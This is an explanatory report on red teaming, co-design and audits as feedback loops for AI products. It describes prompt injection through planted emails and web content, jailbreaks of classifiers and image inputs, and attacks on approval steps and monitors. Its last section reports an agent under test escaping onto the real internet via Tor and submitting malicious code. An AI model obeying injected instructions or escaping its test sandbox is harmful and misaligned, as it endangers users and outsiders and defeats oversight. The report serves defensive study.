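# Red teaming, co-design and audits of AI providers as feedback loops for AI products

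## What the three methods are and how a finding can change a product

Red teaming, co-design and auditing are three ways to find problems in an AI product with help from people who did not build it. A red team tries to make the product fail. Co-design involves the people who will use the product, or be affected by its decisions, in designing it. An auditor checks the product, or the company behind it, against a stated claim or standard and reports a judgement. All three produce findings, which are failures reported in enough detail for someone else to examine. A finding improves the product only when someone with access to the product changes it and checks that the change worked.

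### Models, products and the companies behind them

A model is the trained AI itself, such as a language model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), based on a review of hundreds of academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents, defines a model as trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that combines them. The product people use combines a model with instructions, filters, data sources, tools and an interface. Lawyers and researchers usually call this combination a system. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, makes a similar distinction in *Recital 97* of its preamble, which describes models as essential components that need others, such as a user interface, to become systems.

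The line between model and product affects who is responsible for a failure and where it has to be repaired. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held the developers at fault because the parts they had added around the model had elicited the output. The opposite difficulty arose in Italy in 2023, when the data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model. OpenAI got the service back after adding disclosures to the product, but the data may have stayed embedded in the model.

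Whether a product fails can depend on a single setting. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in which Amazon's face recognition product falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored its recommended confidence threshold of 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the default threshold of 80%.

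A provider is the company that develops and supplies the model or product. A deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or a city. The legal definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page are similar but slightly wider. They also count an organisation as a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A city that commissions a chatbot and gives it the city's name might therefore take on a provider's duties.

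### Where the methods come from

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or product fail, in the role of an attacker or an ordinary user. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes its core as methodically probing a system "as an adversary would". Much of this work targets safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harmful output or action, such as refusal training, filters or account monitoring. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the "red" in the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used red pieces for the enemy. In Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to assess the security of classified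 computer systems.

Co-design means designing a product together with the people who will use it or be affected by it, and giving them a say in decisions. It grew out of Scandinavian participatory design. *Participatory AI* (2025) recounts that strong trade unions there negotiated over the terms of workplace automation in the 1970s. According to *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), the early projects aimed to strengthen the unions so that workers could influence the technology they worked with. Co-design has usually dropped these openly political aims and concentrates on particular products, according to *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023).

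The demanding part of co-design is giving people a say in decisions. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 papers on "participatory AI" and found that most projects consulted people on narrow points and left the key choices to the designers. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) adds that most efforts involve people only briefly or in one phase, while experts still control how the problem is defined and what happens after launch.

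An audit is an independent check of a product or provider against a stated claim or standard, ending in a reported judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which covers any measurement of a model, a product or the organisation that runs it. An audit can include both. AI auditing draws on two older practices. The first is accounting, in which outsiders examine a company's private records and publish a conclusion that investors can rely on. The second is discrimination testing, which Vecchione and colleagues trace from American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, through housing tests in the 1970s in which real people went looking for homes, to studies that send employers matched résumés differing only in signals of race or gender. Some AI auditors work with the provider's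 cooperation, as accountants do, and others work without it, as discrimination testers do.

Red teams and auditors may run similar tests, but their jobs differ. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, repeat a warning from computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who think they are being audited may share less about the weaknesses they know of. The three methods also differ in who decides what counts as a failure. In co-design, users help decide, while auditors follow the standard they are auditing against. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public exercises and treats this as an open question for red teaming.

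### From finding to repair

The feedback loop from a failure to a better product has five steps: find, report, decide, repair and retest. Without this loop, Majumdar and colleagues write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". Someone sees the product fail and records the version, the input, the output and why the output is wrong, so that someone else can examine the failure. Someone with authority then decides whether to fix it and how soon. Majumdar and colleagues point out that an organisation need not address every risk a red team raises, though it gains from knowing about them. The repair may involve training the model further or changing the instructions, a filter or a data source. Testers then repeat the input that caused the failure, along with close variants and ordinary requests that used to work, since a fix can break something else.

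Someone needs to be responsible for the later steps. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for any red-teaming exercise, including who is in charge of the repair, how to judge whether it worked, and how to hold those responsible accountable.

A one-off evaluation is a test done once, usually before launch, on one version of a model or product. It covers only the first two steps, though it can inform the decision to launch. It provides no evidence about a version repaired afterwards, and its result becomes outdated over time even without repairs. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust the model and the software around it and as users change their habits. They want conclusions to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Iterative release continues the loop after launch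 through repeated rounds of release, observation and change. One form is staged release, in which the provider opens the product step by step to more people or more uses.

### An invented example: a city's benefits chatbot

A hypothetical city offers a chatbot that advises residents in English and Spanish on housing and childcare benefits. A software company supplies the chatbot and built it on a language model from a larger AI developer, so the company and the developer are both providers, and the city is the deployer. Besides the model, the product includes a page of instructions, a filter, a stored copy of the benefit rules and a chat window.

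Before launch, the software company hires a red team. One tester plays a resident who wants to hide some earnings. The chatbot refuses the direct request, but in a longer conversation with a plausible cover story, it tells the tester which income to leave off the form. A red team would probably find this because red teams practise getting round refusals. The company rewrites the instructions and adjusts the filter, then retests with the original conversation, variations on it, and honest questions about which income counts. The honest questions are needed because a chatbot that refused to discuss income at all would pass the other two tests but be useless to claimants.

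A design workshop with claimants reveals a different fault. The chatbot asks for monthly income, but several participants work shifts that change from week to week. One of them enters what she earned in her best month, reads that she is over the limit, and gives up. The answer was correct for the number she entered, so a tester with an answer key would have passed it. The designers saw irregular pay as an edge case, an unusual situation they had not planned for, but half the workshop had it. The claimants also help decide how to fix the problem. They want the chatbot to ask about the past eight weeks and to refer borderline cases to a caseworker instead of telling people they are ineligible. Then they try the new version.

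The contract between the city and the company requires accuracy in Spanish to stay within three percentage points of accuracy in English. An auditor asks the chatbot the same 400 questions in each language, checks the answers against the benefit rules, and finds that 92% are right in English and 81% in Spanish. With samples of that size, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of about five points, so even the low end of the range exceeds the limit. Individual users could not have noticed the gap because each sees only their own answers. The cause is old Spanish translations in the stored rules. After the company replaces them, the auditor repeats the comparison with fresh questions, so that correcting only the first 400 answers would not be enough to pass.

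In July, four months after launch, the council raises the income limit for childcare support. Staff update the city's website the same day, but the chatbot relies on a stored copy of the site that refreshes only once a quarter. For weeks it tells families who now qualify that they don't. Earlier tests didn't catch the error because the old answer was still correct when they were run. Caseworkers notice the problem when several families mention the chatbot's advice at the counter. The company links the stored copy to the website, and the city assigns one official to rerun a set of test questions after each rule change.

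None of these four repairs changed the model. An evaluation of the model alone could not have detected the outdated translations or the quarterly refresh, and would have been unlikely to catch the question about monthly income.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

Suppose the chatbot has one more fault: in one conversation out of 1,000 it gives the wrong deadline for an appeal. Call the probability of failure in each conversation p. A single test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

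1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations, a team that runs 500 test conversations has about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once, so the team will more likely than not miss it. It needs about 1,000 tests for a 63% chance and about 3,000 for 95%.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run with no failures would have had only a 5% chance, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this rule for samples above 30 and warns that "zero events detected" does not show a treatment to be harmless. For the chatbot, 500 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.6%, or one conversation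 in 167. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 conversations without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind back to statistical work of 1934.

The city cares about how many people get a wrong answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes a first approximation by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At 20,000 conversations a month, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 20 residents with a wrong deadline. The upper bound after 500 clean tests would allow up to 120. The result also depends on the definition of failure, so the paper repeats its estimate under three definitions, from harmful output alone to a broad one that includes gibberish.

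A report of zero failures therefore means little without the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a published "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule does not even establish that there were no failures. It also found that AI companies count different things when they report such results. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither number can simply be used as n in the formulas above.

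Both formulas also assume that the test conversations are independent, come from the same mix that residents will bring, and have a constant failure rate. Red teaming deliberately breaks that assumption. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes its methods as seeking to elicit a failure, which is a different task from estimating how often the failure occurs across a population of inputs. If the city's red team gets advice on hiding income in 40 of 500 attempts, that doesn't mean 8% of residents will get it, since most will never ask. Nor would 500 failed attacks show that the system mishandles irregular pay at most 0.6% of the time, because no attacker typed in a shift worker's wages. Time limits distort the counts further. Feffer and colleagues report that some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

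A small test can help forecast rare failures in a widely used product. Evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries, while products handle billions a day. To address this mismatch, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, developed a method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Instead of recording whether each query failed once, they estimated how often it would fail if asked repeatedly. They then used the ten worst queries to estimate how bad the worst would be in a far larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. The method still requires test queries from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial with early users can partly supply these but cannot account for changes over time. The council's new income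 limit in July is one such change.

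## How a company's own red team works

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all employ people to attack the company's own AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's team works. Microsoft set the team up in 2018, when it mostly looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models. Between 2021 and October 2024, it ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of these were apps and features, 16% were plugins, 15% were copilots (Microsoft's name for AI assistants that work inside other software) and 24% were models on their own.

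### Choosing a harm and a person to imitate

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting a red-team operation by asking what harm could come to someone in the real world, then working backwards to the ways it could happen. A team that starts from a clever attack is less likely to find anything that matters outside the test.

The team narrows the list by considering what the product can do and where people will use it. Testing a small model with requests disguised in an encoding wastes time if the model cannot read the encoding. Greater ability can bring new weaknesses. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 language models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. The setting affects how much damage a language model can do, which is a lot when it summarises patient records but little when it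 helps with creative writing.

The team then decides whom to imitate and describes each case under five headings. The *system* is the bare model or finished product the team is testing. The *actor* is the person the testers play. The *tactics* are the steps the testers take, which they match where possible to public catalogues of attack methods from computer security. The *weakness* is the flaw that lets those steps succeed, and the *impact* is the harm that follows.

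Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer who sends the user an email with instructions hidden in it and never uses the assistant directly. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The weakness it exploits is that language models often fail to distinguish their instructions from the text they are supposed to read. The assistant might then show the user a harmful link, and the impact depends on where the link leads. The link could install malicious software or give the scammer private data. Separating the weakness from the impact helps the people who fix the problem, since one weakness can lead to several harms and may need more than one fix.

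Three of the team's published cases fit the scheme like this:

| System | Actor | What the testers did | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | User in distress | Held conversations in that role | Poor safety training | Possible harm to the user's mental health |
| Image generator | Average user | Asked for scenes without stating anyone's gender | Bias in the model | Images that may reinforce stereotypes |
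| Video-processing product | Attacker | Sent the product a specially made file | Outdated software component | Access to internal resources |

### Testing the whole product

Two products built on the same model can have different weaknesses, so the team attacks the product as a whole where it can. In one operation the testers used handwritten inputs to combine several weaknesses, step by step, and extract private user data. Academic researchers have developed attacks that calculate the most damaging input, but these take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well or better, and real attackers are more likely to use them.

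In the video case, a well-known type of security flaw was in the product's old version of FFmpeg, a common open-source component for handling video, and not in the model. The product team updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases and report a repair only for this one.

Even a test of the model alone has to cover every kind of input it accepts. In another case, the team tested a model that takes both pictures and text. It usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers asked in text, but often complied when they made the request through a picture. Testing only text would have made the model seem safer than it was.

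### Recording the finding and handing it over

A flaw like the one in the video component is fairly easy to write up, because someone else can reproduce it, explain it and judge how serious it is. Harmful or biased output is harder to write up. The testers may have a prompt that once produced a bad answer without knowing how often it does so, why, or whether other people would agree that the answer is harmful.

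The team dealt with the first of these problems when it tested the image generator. The testers wrote prompts about people in common situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. They needed many pictures because the generator produces a different one each time, and a single picture of a female secretary can't show whether it favours women in that role. If the generator made the secretary a woman half the time, 50 pictures would contain between 18 and 32 female secretaries in about 97% of such tests. A count of 45 would be strong evidence of a skew. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the pictures but no counts, so readers can't tell how biased the generator was.

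At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks and reports them to the product teams, which have the resources to develop repairs. This division is practical because a team that has tested over 100 products cannot maintain them all, and isolating a video component takes someone who knows what else depends on it. It also means that the people who found a fault do not have to defend their own repair. But once the red team has reported, the rest of the feedback loop depends on the product team and its managers, though Microsoft did put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair.

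### Users who mean no harm

Most safety research assumes a hostile user, but Microsoft's team also plays people who have lost someone close to them, want mental health advice or say they intend to harm themselves. The team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the AI's replies. The guidelines describe the situation to test, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and grade the possible harm to the user by severity.

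Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it "probably worse" for a well-meaning user to get harmful output by accident than for an attacker to get the same output on purpose. They don't argue this at length, but the case of the distressed user suggests why. An attacker who gets around the safeguards wanted the output and knows what it is, while someone who turns to a chatbot in despair has not asked for anything harmful and may act on the reply. An accidental failure also takes no skill or effort, so it can happen to anyone who types something similar.

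The "probably" is needed because attackers can use the output against other people. In another case, the team jailbroke a language model and connected it to speech software to see whether it could run a phone scam from start to finish. The victims of such a scam would be as innocent as the distressed user, and there could be many of them. The comparison holds for the same output with the same reader, so it doesn't mean that attacks are the smaller problem overall.

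### What automation does

By 2024 Microsoft had too many products for its red team to test by hand. The team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that produces variations on a prompt, runs known attack strategies and scores the replies. It lets a few people cover many more kinds of attack and repeat a prompt enough times to estimate how often a failure occurs.

The team still needs experts most for scoring replies. A language model can tell whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They had to bring in specialists for several operations. Language and culture cause similar difficulties. When the team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages,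 although the later stages of training used only English. That result may not hold for languages with less training text, and people in different countries also disagree about what is harmful.

Companies have since automated much more of the attack. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, from November 2024, describes automated red teamers that often repeated known attacks or came up with new ones that did not work. A year later, the company had one that found strategies missing from both its human red teaming and outside reports. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack an AI agent that can click and type on the user's behalf in the Atlas web browser. The attacker could try out each attack in a simulator and study the agent's reasoning before settling on a final version.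 In one demonstration, the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent's model, strengthened the safeguards around it and shipped the update to all Atlas users.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger successor. OpenAI trained GPT-Red together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and still finishing their task, so each side's progress forced the other to improve. OpenAI then reran a 2025 contest in which people had tried to plant instructions for an AI agent. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, against 13% for the human red teamers. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It got the machine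 to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still in testing at publication.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6, whose strongest version now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. That is a large improvement, but it measures resistance to the attacker the model trained against, and a different attacker might do better. The contest with humans is also limited, because it used scenarios where success was clear. The agent either carried out the planted instruction or did not, while there is no such test for a reply to a grieving user.

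Other companies offer red-teaming agents to their customers. Microsoft (2025) has one that developers can run repeatedly while they build a product, to catch faults introduced by changes. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode. The operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them, grades the results and writes the report. In a trial on Meta's Llama Scout model, about 85% of the attacks succeeded, and the operators wrote no code. Dreadnode says work that used to take weeks now takes hours. *Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* (Narcisi, 2026) reports that Cisco's red-teaming product uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Criminals could also use such a tool, so Cisco restricts it to authorised targets and ties each test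 to a named operator.

In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026), the head of Google's red teams, advises teams to automate one part of a manual exercise at a time and connect the parts later. He is mainly concerned with criminals who use AI agents to break into company networks, a wider subject than faults in AI products, but the method would suit both.

People still decide what an automated attacker looks for, and their wording affects what it finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacking model and its method fixed and varied only the instructions. They rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and used each version for 100 attacks on each of five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named a broad kind of harm, or one very specific harm, produced more successful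 attacks than those in between. Including examples was associated with more successful attacks and defining the harm with fewer, although a careful organiser might well add definitions to help. Earlier studies found that automation gives wider coverage but lacks a sense of context and ethical judgement, so *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) divides the work into tasks for machines, tasks for people with AI help, and tasks reserved for people.

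### What red teamers say about their managers

Microsoft's red team wrote its own account and published it under the company's name, so it is unlikely to mention an operation that a manager stopped. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) heard about such cases in their interviews for *Organization Matters* with 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it, including company employees, contractors and university researchers.

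In these interviews, red teaming usually came late. Eleven participants said it started after developers had built the software, and four mentioned tests just before release. A serious finding at that stage may mean redesigning something that the company considers finished. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the defenders) win. Another had worked on weather prediction software, where his team paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The managers at first liked the team's invented weather disasters and thought of using them for publicity, but later they became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

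At other companies, the red team had little room to look for anything new. On one social media platform, four people checked an AI that writes comments under users' posts. Each was given part of a list of forbidden keywords, and their discussions never went beyond the list. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety because it did not want to be the least.

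Few of the red teamers had much contact with users. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers such as teenagers, people who easily believe what they read, and the customers of the shop. One company brought users into its tests, but it picked especially aggressive ones to act as attackers. A red team with so little contact with ordinary users would struggle to play Microsoft's distressed user convincingly. The team on an AI therapy project had closer contact with users, and when a test user showed signs of distress, it arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

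Eleven of 15 participants had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. They said this before OpenAI published its work on GPT-Red, and better tools may have changed some minds since. A stronger automated attacker would do less to address their complaint that software lacks the feeling needed to recognise some harmful content. The work also wears people down. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to staff who spent their days looking at disturbing output. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams provide this support and let people step away from the work.

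These interviews show that such pressures exist, but not how common they are. Ren and colleagues found participants through social networks and referrals, so the group may share contacts and opinions. More than half had under a year of experience, and five were university researchers with no product to defend. The accounts of managers who wanted the defenders to win come from two contractors, whose employers depended on keeping clients happy. Staff on a permanent team may have more or less freedom to report bad news.

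### What companies publish

An outsider can seldom tell which of these descriptions fits a given company. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues examined six well-known exercises, most of them by AI companies, along with 104 research papers, and found no common standard for reporting. Many exercises had only a vague aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. The organisers published examples of their findings in only three of the six cases, though one of them released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks. It was often impossible to tell whether anyone had dealt with the problems. The survey relied on public documents, so some companies may have done more than they disclosed. Feffer and colleagues asked that reports state at least what the exercise cost, whether it met the goals set beforehand, what repairs followed and what other tests the product went through.

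Some accounts have improved since then, but general practice still lags behind them. OpenAI's report on Atlas names the product and describes the problem and what changed, and its report on GPT-Red gives success rates before and after training. OpenAI chose both examples for publication, and neither report includes the cost. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of tests of AI agents already in use. It adds seven kinds of failure to the company's list and reports that testers most consistently exploited the step where a person has to approve an action, for instance by wearing people down with requests. But Microsoft describes frequencies only in words such as "high", and does not name the products or say which of them it repaired.

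The 2026 review of 228 manual and automated exercises by Feffer and colleagues finds the same unevenness. Some organisers publish their full instructions, while others withhold them to prevent misuse. Some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions, which makes a success rate hard to interpret because the wording can change it so much. In computer security, the red team and its host agree on scope, rules and reporting before the test begins. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) finds that AI red teaming still lacks the same commitment.

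All six exercises in the 2024 survey found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. That may have been reasonable if the problems were fixed well, but too little has been published to judge. Feffer and colleagues suspect that a company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, because it has a conflict of interest. Outside teams may be more willing to recommend it, but they often lack the power to enforce it.

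## Red teaming by outside experts, government institutes and the public

A provider can also ask outsiders to attack its product. They may know things its staff do not, such as how a biology laboratory works or which rumours circulate before an election in a particular country. They also have less reason to worry about the launch date. But the provider usually decides how much they can see and what happens to their findings.

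### Setting up an outside exercise

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how the company organises them. OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know where the model is likely to have improved. For each area, they ask what harm could occur, who would cause it and who would be harmed. They gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own when testing GPT-4, but were more concerned about misleading pictures and stereotypes with DALL-E 3. The outside red teamers can then add areas or make them more specific.

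OpenAI chooses red teamers to suit the product, since the right mix of professions, ages, locations and languages varies. It may approach individual experts, academic groups or companies that specialise in red teaming. For its o1 models, scientists helped judge how well the models could plan biology experiments and handle questions about laboratory safety.

What the testers can find depends on the version they get, and no version suits every purpose:

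| What testers get | What they can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restrains it | Hard to use, and unlike the version the public will get |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards, such as refusal training | Whether those safeguards work, while there is time to change them | Still unlike the finished product |
| Unreleased model with filters around it as well | Whether model and filters work together | May lack account monitoring and bans |
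| Released product | What users actually face | The public already has it |

OpenAI's instructions to testers cover what the model or product can do, which safeguards it has, which risks matter most and how to record results. If OpenAI is looking for unforeseen risks, it lets testers explore freely. Otherwise it may specify the subject, the kind of attacker to imitate and the format of the report. A typical record contains the prompt, the output, the kind of harm, and a severity rating with the tester's reasons.

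Ahmad and colleagues call fair pay, informed consent and mental health support crucial, but they give no rates of pay. They justify confidentiality on the grounds that a little-known jailbreak could help criminals if it leaked. But confidentiality could also stop testers from telling the public about findings that the provider ignored. Early access also gives testers with their own research or business interests a head start over competitors.

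After the exercise, OpenAI checks each example against its policies. If none applies, staff decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and OpenAI may disagree about what is acceptable, and when they do, OpenAI decides.

Some findings have led to fixes. Testers of DALL-E 2 found that a type of indirect description got sexual images past the safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before launch. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI added safeguards and a test that detects when the voice departs from the approved ones. For DALL-E 3, the company had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and turned the collection into an automated test. Such a test lets the company check later versions for the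 same faults without hiring the experts again, but it only covers faults that someone has already found.

### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

Two government bodies have had much closer access than most outside testers: America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both work with AI companies under voluntary agreements.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and browses websites for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the product was built, and the team later attacked the released version. The team, which included specialists in computer security and AI agents, found two previously unknown flaws. These could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer the agent was using in that session and then impersonate the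 user on any website where the user was logged in.

At first CAISI thought the flaws were harmless because the product's other protections seemed to stop anyone from exploiting them. Further work showed that an attacker could get past those protections by also hijacking the agent through prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

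CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Few findings in AI products have such a clear path from report to fix. It helped that the attack's result was unmistakable and that part of the cause was in ordinary software, which engineers can often correct without retraining a model. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI retried the attack after the fix.

### The UK institute's work on biological safeguards

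AISI worked with OpenAI for longer and with a different aim. From May 2025, its team of red teamers and biosecurity experts looked for ways to make ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 help with biological weapons and similar misuse. The team was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get round the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests.

OpenAI gave AISI much that a real attacker would lack. The testers saw unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and they could use versions of the models with some safeguards removed. They could also read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger, which helped them see why an attack had failed. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately, along with the account bans that would normally have ended their work.

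AISI and OpenAI repeated the same cycle through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. Their technical teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which OpenAI reviewed and sorted by priority. Some led to changes in the product's software, others to changes in how OpenAI enforces its rules, and others to further training of the classifiers, the models that sort text into permitted and forbidden. AISI also found settings in the finished product that let harmful inputs or outputs bypass the moderation system. OpenAI corrected those settings and tested its monitors against the universal jailbreaks AISI had found.

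This access makes testing faster but the results harder to interpret. If testers found a jailbreak only because they had the monitor's private reasoning and an account that couldn't be banned, their success doesn't show much about how easily a criminal could have found it. But if testers fail even with these advantages, the safeguards are probably strong, at least against methods the testers thought of.

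According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks still existed towards the end of testing, but finding one took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so an ordinary account would probably have been banned before its owner succeeded. That reasoning is sound for an attacker who develops the jailbreak on OpenAI's product with a single account, but weaker for one who has many accounts or works out most of the method on another model.

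In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. A safeguard that took experts weeks to beat by hand in 2025 may take less effort to beat when software does most of the search.

### Anthropic's account and who tells the story

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day as OpenAI's account, describes how both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection from none to full, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. It also shared the classifiers' scores, which showed the testers how close each attempt had come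 to succeeding. The teams were in touch daily during critical periods.

The testers got past the classifiers by attaching false labels to the text and by disguising harmful requests in several ways. Anthropic patched the weakness to false labels. After the testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic decided that blocking only that attack would leave similar ones open, so it redesigned the structure of its safeguards. This is the better kind of repair, because a patch for one input does little to stop the next variation. But Anthropic gives no attack counts or success rates from before and after the redesign, so readers cannot tell how much it helped.

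Most public information about this work comes from the companies whose products were tested. AISI's announcement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Both companies admitted embarrassing failures, and an institute could have objected if an account had been badly wrong, so there is no reason to think they invented the events. Their selection of what to report is harder to trust, because neither describes a finding it decided not to fix, and OpenAI does not say whether all of AISI's reports led to changes.

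AISI extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft partnership covers dangerous capabilities and safeguard testing. In July 2026, AISI reported on attacks against the monitors that AI companies use internally.

All this still depends on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. They report that in September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that AISI got its access back after 17 days. The US government's tests of AI models' hacking abilities are also voluntary, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

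### When agents under test attacked real targets

In the summer of 2026, several tests of AI agents put people outside the tests at risk. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI was running a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an AI agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. One agent had gone onto the real internet and submitted malicious code to a public software project. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

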